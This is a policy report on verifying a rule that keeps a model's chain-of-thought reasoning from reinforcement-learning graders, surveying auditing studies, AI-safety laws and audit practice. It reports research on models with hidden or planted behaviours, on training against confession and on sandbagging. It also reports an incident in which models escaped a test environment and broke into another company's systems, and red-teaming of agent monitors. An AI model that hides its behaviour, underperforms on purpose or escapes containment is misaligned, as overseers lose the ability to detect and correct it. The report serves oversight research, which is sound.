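The training data made the difference, because all three successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the invented documents in it. These documents made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the pretraining sample the teams received. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only prompted the model, much as Team 4 did. Team 3 noticed repeated mentions of reward models and planned to search the data for them, but a coincidence involving an invented name led it to the documents slightly sooner. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the model's odd behaviours. Without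 the data, it could not rule out that the developer had directly trained the model to show each one.

A filter should have removed the markers of a hidden scratchpad from the fine-tuning examples, but it missed them in 44 of about 70,000, and those markers gave Team 2 a useful clue. This is the kind of mistake that worries a regulator enforcing the example rule.

The successful teams had advantages that a regulator might lack. The data sample was genuine, and it included the invented documents that stated what the model had learned. A developer trying to deceive a regulator would have left those documents out of the sample. The experiment also had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it cannot show how often such audits succeed.

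*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue. A stronger auditor might do better.

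The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor found more than 80 per cent of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer that wanted to hide something could choose the training method that is harder to audit.

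Access to an earlier checkpoint can reveal more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers averaged the difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When they added this average to the model's activity as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI auditor with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than auditors that could only chat with the models. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, so the method may work less well on a frontier model's reinforcement learning, which covers many kinds of task.

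It is also unclear how far these results apply to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about audits of planted behaviours in general. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform, reports that some techniques looked promising only after the auditors knew which models were doing so.

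### Using test results under the example rule

To check the example rule, an auditor could compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The most suspicious finding would be a model that cheats as often as before but no longer mentions cheating in its reasoning. This could have an innocent explanation, because penalising answers or training on an earlier model's output can change the reasoning too. A breach may also leave no visible sign, since OpenAI's monitorability scores stayed fairly constant in models whose graders had read the reasoning.

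A regulator could therefore demand the graders' inputs when such a score falls sharply, without treating the fall as proof of a violation. A good score should not exempt a developer from that demand, because a dishonest developer that knows the test can keep training the model until it passes.

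## What do current laws let a regulator see?

A regulator needs legal power to demand a grader's inputs, and few regulators have it. As of December 2026, the American states that regulate frontier AI let developers choose their training methods, and the European Union mostly does the same. China has rules on training data, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves plans for retraining medical software. None of them has a rule on what graders may read during reinforcement learning. They differ far more in what officials may ask to see.

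### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10²⁶ operations, but the developer does not have to describe either.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities the developer considers dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

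Before releasing a new model, the developer also publishes a transparency report. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and gives product information such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data. SB 53 itself does not require developers to describe training stages, graders or rewards.

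SB 53 also gives officials no power to inspect the records behind these documents. It mentions external verifiability only once, when it requires the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could check which developers and models the law covers. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the redacted information for five years. The law does not require them to keep training logs or old code.

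The example rule could still become binding in California if a developer adopted it voluntarily. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can sue those that do not. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI companies' staff, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. If a developer's framework relied on monitors that read a model's reasoning and included a promise that no grader would ever see that reasoning, a leak like the one at Anthropic would break state law. A developer that had made no such promise could train against the chain of thought openly. A developer could also withdraw the promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days, without any official's approval.

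SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception would probably protect a careless developer that wrongly announced that its graders had never seen the reasoning, though a court might ask whether that belief was reasonable if nobody had read even 100 samples. The exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so an honest mistake there can still lead to a fine.

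Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers only events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, so a leak would not by itself count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's text of the act, closely follows California's law and requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours.

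The more important difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers report the share of reinforcement learning attempts in which a grader received the model's reasoning. Officials would still rely on the developer's own figure, because the Act does not provide for inspections.

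*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies away.

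In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described this as the only audit requirement in any American AI law. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee organisations that do such audits, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a broader shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

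The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, the most substantial of which is to follow its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover graders, the auditor may have little reason to look at them. If it commits the developer to keeping the reasoning from graders, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. An auditor might reasonably decide that a leak affecting 0.01 per cent of attempts was not material.

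Officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests if officials obtain them. The drafters evidently thought that might happen, but the Act does not require developers to hand over these documents.

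California also considered requiring audits. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to document the training process itself. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. The file must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, the training data, and the amount of computing used.

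The rewards used in reinforcement learning are arguably part of what a model is designed to optimise for. An official in Brussels could therefore read a description of the graders that an official in California would never receive. The description would not reveal an accidental leak, because a careless developer would believe its filter was working and describe it that way.

The EU AI Act's rules on training cover the data developers use and leave them free to choose how to train on it. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting copyright holders' refusals to let their works be mined for data. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

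Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. According to Kodama and Chen, these duties apply to any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance in another way.

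In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies outside the Code that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, including requests about changes made at any point in a model's life. Requests about changes could help a regulator find later training that broke the example rule.

The Code also requires independent evaluators for most new frontier models. Depending on the risks they are assessing, these evaluators may receive the model's chain of thought and information about its training data. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. They assess the dangers of the finished model, so they would not necessarily learn what its graders had read.

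Two of the Commission's powers could let it see more. Under Article 91, it can request the technical file and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Enforcement of these provisions began in August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

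The power to request information probably covers logs of what each grader received. But the request has to concern compliance with the Act, which has no rule about graders. The AI Office would need to connect the logs to compliance, for example by showing that a developer's risk assessment depended on the model reasoning openly. The developer would also need to have kept the logs.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
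|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Required account of training | None, though another state law covers training data | None | None | Methods, design choices, objective, data and computing |
| Who can look behind the documents | Nobody under this law | Nobody, but a new office can add reporting duties | An auditor whom the developer hires | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
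| Yardstick | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The Act, with the Code of Practice as one way to comply |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Can disclosure laws be enforced?

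SB 53 makes companies publish documents but largely fails to give anyone the means to check them. The Attorney General can easily show that a company failed to publish a framework, but showing that it broke a promise about its graders would take evidence from inside the company, and the law has no routine procedure for obtaining it. A lawsuit would let the state demand documents, but the Attorney General would first need grounds to sue. An employee might provide those grounds, since California and Illinois both protect certain staff who report violations.

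The fines are also small for companies of this size. The state laws' penalty clauses do not require a developer to withdraw or retrain a model, so a developer that is caught pays the fine and keeps what it gained. Breaking the rule is profitable on average if the gain exceeds εL, where ε is the probability that officials detect the violation and L is the fine. With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of detection, that threshold is $500,000. Avoiding several more weeks of training would probably be worth more than that to a developer with over $500 million in revenue.

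That calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation, which may deter it more than the fine. A court might also count several violations in one case. In the EU the maximum fine rises with turnover, and would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The Commission can also call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. It can separately fine a developer for supplying misleading information in response to a request, which gives a developer that has cut corners a reason to answer truthfully.

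*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the case for the Californian approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules in a fast-changing field if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and requires them to disclose evidence about how these work. Later laws can draw on that evidence.

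This argument applies well to the example rule, because researchers do not yet know how much pressure on a model's reasoning is safe. A legislature that banned all such pressure today might have to reverse itself. Requiring developers instead to report what they showed their graders and how their models' reasoning changed would give the legislature a better basis for deciding.

The law provides less for the second half of the slogan, verification. SB 53 lets officials receive reports, listen to employees and sue over false statements, but it gives them no right to examine a training run. Singer and colleagues nonetheless write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The report accepts that more should follow SB 53 and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Since contributing to it, one member of the writing group has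 joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

### Federal promises and federal subpoenas

The federal government has so far preferred agreements with companies. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord on what it calls "super intelligence" and an executive order. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

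The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

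The auditors have no set date to finish. The deadline for hiring them falls a month before the standards are due, and the standards will be the companies' own. A regulator could rely on such an audit to check the example rule only if the company had chosen to include the rule and agreed to share the findings.

The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could also affect the states. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act only if the federal version requires audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

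The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has shown that an agency can demand AI companies' records without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

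The FTC was using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that its graders never saw the chain of thought, the FTC could demand the records behind that claim. A claim can be deceptive under this law even if the company sincerely believed it, so good faith would protect the company less than it would under SB 53.

This power is limited as a way to verify training. The FTC would have to show that the company's claim mattered to consumers, and it would have no claim to investigate if the company had said nothing about its graders. Investigations also tend to start from a suspicion, whereas a regulator enforcing the example rule would want to check developers it had no reason to suspect. The FTC can subpoena the records a company has, but this does not prove that they are complete or genuine.

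### Rules about training itself

China comes closest to prescribing how developers train general-purpose models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require lawful sources of training data. If people label data during development, the provider must write clear labelling rules and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. Unlike the American state laws, the Measures also require a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors any technical help and data they need.

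A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical thresholds for some of these duties, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider must not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. People then inspect at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent of those items must be acceptable. If the provider also screens the data with keywords or classifiers, it must sample at least 10 per cent of the set, and at least 98 per cent of the sample must pass. At least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety.

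The last of these is a mandated training procedure in the full sense, because it prescribes a step the developer must carry out. The provider does most of the checking, either itself or through someone it hires, and submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities. If a provider has been careless but follows the sampling instructions, it will probably discover widespread contamination, but a dishonest provider could sample from a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on, unless inspectors use their powers to obtain the real data.

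A similar pass rate would be too lenient for the example rule. If a regulator examined 4,000 reinforcement learning attempts and required that graders had not seen the reasoning in at least 96 per cent of them, a developer could pass with up to 160 exposures. Mythos Preview would almost certainly fail, with about 204 exposures at Anthropic's August estimate of 5.1 per cent. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 2.7 per cent, would pass with about 108, and so would GPT-5.4 Thinking with about 60. The sample is large enough to reveal all of these leaks, so the regulator would only need to set a stricter limit.

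For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can instead authorise planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a significant change to a device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since 2022, the law has let the manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should specify the intended changes, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test the result, and what risks the changes could create. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again, but a change outside the plan may require a new application.

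As under the American state laws, the company writes the procedure it must follow, but an FDA reviewer examines it first and can refuse it. The manufacturer then has to document each change in its quality records, which FDA inspectors can examine when they visit. The inspectors do not watch the retraining, so they have to judge from those records whether the manufacturer followed the procedure.

A regulator could apply the same method to the example rule. Before a training run began, it would approve the developer's plan for filtering out the reasoning, logging the graders' inputs and testing samples. The developer would have to decide in advance what counted as a breach, which might have prevented the confusion at Anthropic over Opus 4. The FDA also requires a retrained device to meet performance targets set out in the plan, such as a minimum accuracy in detecting a disease, so a serious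 error in retraining has a good chance of showing up in the results. That safeguard would be much weaker here, because a model could meet every performance target even if its grader had read its reasoning.

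## What can auditors with inside access establish?

Auditors working inside a company can compare its training policy with what its staff and software actually did. The testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need this access because tests of a finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development. Under the example rule, the main advantage is that an auditor can read the text that reached each grader.

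### Auditing the example rule

The auditor would first check how the developer's written policy defines a grader and what it counts as seeing the reasoning, then compare both definitions with the law. At Anthropic, an auditor might have discovered at this step that staff misunderstood one another about Opus 4. If the policy exempts programs that only count tokens, the auditor should ask the regulator whether that is acceptable before examining any logs.

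Next, the auditor finds out who can change a grader. Graders are software, so the company's version-control system should show who wrote each change, who approved it and when. The auditor picks some recent changes and checks whether anyone responsible for the rule approved them before training began. If nobody had that responsibility, as Redwood Research suspects happened at Anthropic, the auditor has found a weakness even if no reasoning has leaked yet.

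The auditor then draws a sample of grader inputs from a list, which the auditor can build from records of the jobs that ran on the company's chips. The developer should not supply the list or choose the sample, because the training team may have forgotten an environment. The sample should include at least one attempt from every environment, extra attempts from late in training, and enough random attempts to catch a fault large enough to concern the regulator.

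To compare the logs with the policy, the auditor searches these inputs for reasoning, and also checks that the approved version of each grader ran and that the number of logged attempts matches the number used in training. Even an honest company's logs are likely to have gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI in which the transcripts were missing about 10 per cent of the activity of the company's AI agents, because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. An auditor who finds such a gap has to establish whether the missing attempts involved particular graders.

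Interviews help the auditor make sense of the records. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. An auditor might ask engineers separately what happens when the filter cannot parse an attempt, whether anyone changed a grader during a run, and which environments they trust least. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell on-site reviewers things they would not put in a formal document, including concerns they have not raised with management.

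Finally, the auditor follows up every exception. For each exposed attempt, the auditor establishes when the fault began, which other attempts it affected, whether training used them, and which later models started from an affected checkpoint. The auditor also establishes who noticed the fault first, which can show whether the developer was careless or cutting corners. If an engineer reported the leak three weeks before release and a manager decided to carry on, the developer was cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference if the developer refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields already provide.

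Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer's own systems and staff. Auditors can usually find an honest developer's mistakes in its records, but a developer that planned to deceive them could have altered the logs or removed a whole run from the job records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of audit confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access available at the levels below it.

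| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as expected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought, some internal information and the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
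| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights, training data, detailed logs and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
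| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Several million dollars a year is about 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest companies subject to California's main duties, and far less for the largest. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

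Audits at the two lower levels can find unintentional errors but are less likely to find intentional fraud. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence over several months, but still assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company is not being deceptive. A larger sample does not remove the second assumption, because if a developer has replaced the real grader inputs with clean ones, the auditor could read a million of them and find nothing wrong. At the two higher levels, auditors can test the records themselves, for example by checking them against an account of what the company's chips were doing.

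The audit of the example rule described above is roughly an AAL-2 audit. It should catch most careless developers. It might also catch a corner-cutting developer, because some of the developer's staff already know about the decision it has to hide, but Brundage and colleagues list corner-cutting as detectable only from AAL-3 up. Even at AAL-3, they write, someone who believed that the company would take any opportunity to cheat would not rely on the audit when the stakes were very high.

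Brundage and colleagues' descriptions of their levels suggest how much access an auditor would need to support each of the five claims that make up compliance, although they do not apply the levels to individual training rules.

| Claim | Lowest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is precise enough to check | AAL-1 | The auditor needs only the rule and the developer's written policy |
| The developer carried out the required step | AAL-2 | Samples of training logs show whether the filter ran |
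| The step worked on every attempt and for every grader | AAL-2 for common faults, AAL-3 for rare ones | An AAL-2 auditor can miss faults outside the sample |
| Completeness | AAL-3 for major runs, AAL-4 for small ones | An AAL-2 auditor cannot detect undisclosed training |
| Model identity | AAL-2 | The auditor compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models |

These levels assume that the developer is not forging evidence. Against a determined deceiver, every claim except the first would probably need AAL-4.

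Completeness is hard to establish even with an honest developer, because an AAL-3 auditor can rule out undisclosed runs only if they are above an agreed size. Reinforcement learning can be a small part of a model's total training, as it was for Olmo 3.1, and a very short run could break the example rule. The agreed size would therefore have to be small, which makes the accounting harder.

### What companies have let reviewers see

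In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Companies have since given some reviewers considerably more access.

Several outside reviews in 2025 and 2026 examined a company's own risk report. METR received both unredacted and redacted drafts for its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted version of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also used non-public material, but still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

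Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a broader exercise in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

A reviewer of a company's report still depends on what the company chooses to share. When Redwood Research first reviewed OpenAI's account of how it accidentally graded the chain of thought, it struggled to evaluate key claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they thought one worrying scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. An auditor with access to the logs could have checked that claim.

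Embedded assessors come closer to having that access. They usually work in the company's offices and, in the full version of the idea, have roughly the same access as comparable employees. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

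That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was the investigation that found gaps in the transcripts. The reviewers planned two days on site but stayed six. They could not query the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Analysing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000 in computing, as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might. An audit of grader inputs should be much cheaper per record, because an ordinary program can search them for copied reasoning.

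*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise with access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and about a dozen staff. Rein and Kaufman examined how much of the company's AI agent activity was monitored and found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic granted METR such access in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

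Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for inside access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected alignment tests, safety documents and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

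Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may also be too narrow to check the example rule, because the auditor needs to know what the grader received. Transcripts show what the model wrote, and the published terms do not mention graders' code or inputs.

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. But in early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

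NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to host them.

For a regulator, the main weakness of these arrangements is that they are voluntary. The company can limit what an assessor investigates, and sometimes nobody requests an outside review at all. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

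### Objections to inside audits

Developers worry about leaks of commercial secrets. Auditors checking the example rule would see details of reinforcement learning, which are sensitive enough that OpenAI would not publish even the scale of its own. On-site auditors might also overhear conversations about unrelated projects. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote access, which often exposes login credentials over the internet. The company can require auditors to use company devices, log what they open and screen their notes before they leave. Lawyers in patent cases already inspect an opponent's source code on secured computers without removing copies. These precautions would suit the example rule well, because an auditor can count exposed attempts without removing copies of them.

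Secrecy also affects what auditors can publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the company to keep a right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, though not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redaction to be a political and commercial question. Chiodo's objection is weaker if the regulator receives the full report and only the public version is redacted.

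*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. There is less reason to delay telling a regulator about a breach of the example rule, particularly if the developer is about to release the model.

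An auditor's findings could also end up in court. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments could therefore expose companies that agree to them while protecting those that refuse. Requiring audits by law would remove that disadvantage.

Few people can do this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check a job that none of them understands. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hire specialist subcontractors, and that an accreditation programme certify auditors for particular kinds of work. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Accreditation would help a regulator identify competent auditors, but it would not quickly produce more of them.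 The shortage may be less severe for a narrow rule, since checking grader inputs requires fewer specialists than judging whether a whole company is safe.

Audits can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, an audit that covers only the stage a developer calls reinforcement learning could miss a preference stage in which a judge model reads the trained model's reasoning.

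Auditors may also be too close to the companies they examine. Edwards calls placing auditors alongside employees a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who socialise with staff to find it harder to criticise the company. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a board member of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had moved to METR. METR replied that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended, and it has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies.

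Regulators of other industries limit such ties with waiting periods. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and, from AAL-3 upwards, to be paid by someone other than the company. The next section discusses evidence from other industries on how much the source of payment matters.

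Even a sound audit can become outdated within weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Under the example rule, a finding might lapse whenever the developer added a training environment, changed the filter or resumed training.

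Between full audits, a scanner could check every grader input and alert the auditor to any reasoning it found. OpenAI's scanner for past runs suggests this is practical. The auditor could test the scanner by passing reasoning to a grader in a trial run and waiting for the alert. An alert would show that the scanner worked on the training it covered, but a dishonest developer could still train a model on machines where the scanner was not running.

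## What happened when other regulators checked procedures they could not watch?

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and no experiment has shown how much this affects what AI auditors report. Regulators of factories, drug makers, cars and company accounts have relied on similar arrangements for decades, and there is evidence on how well some of their checks worked.

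### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

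In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

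The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated some of these auditors' readings, without having warned them that this might happen. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

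Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from selecting more honest firms.

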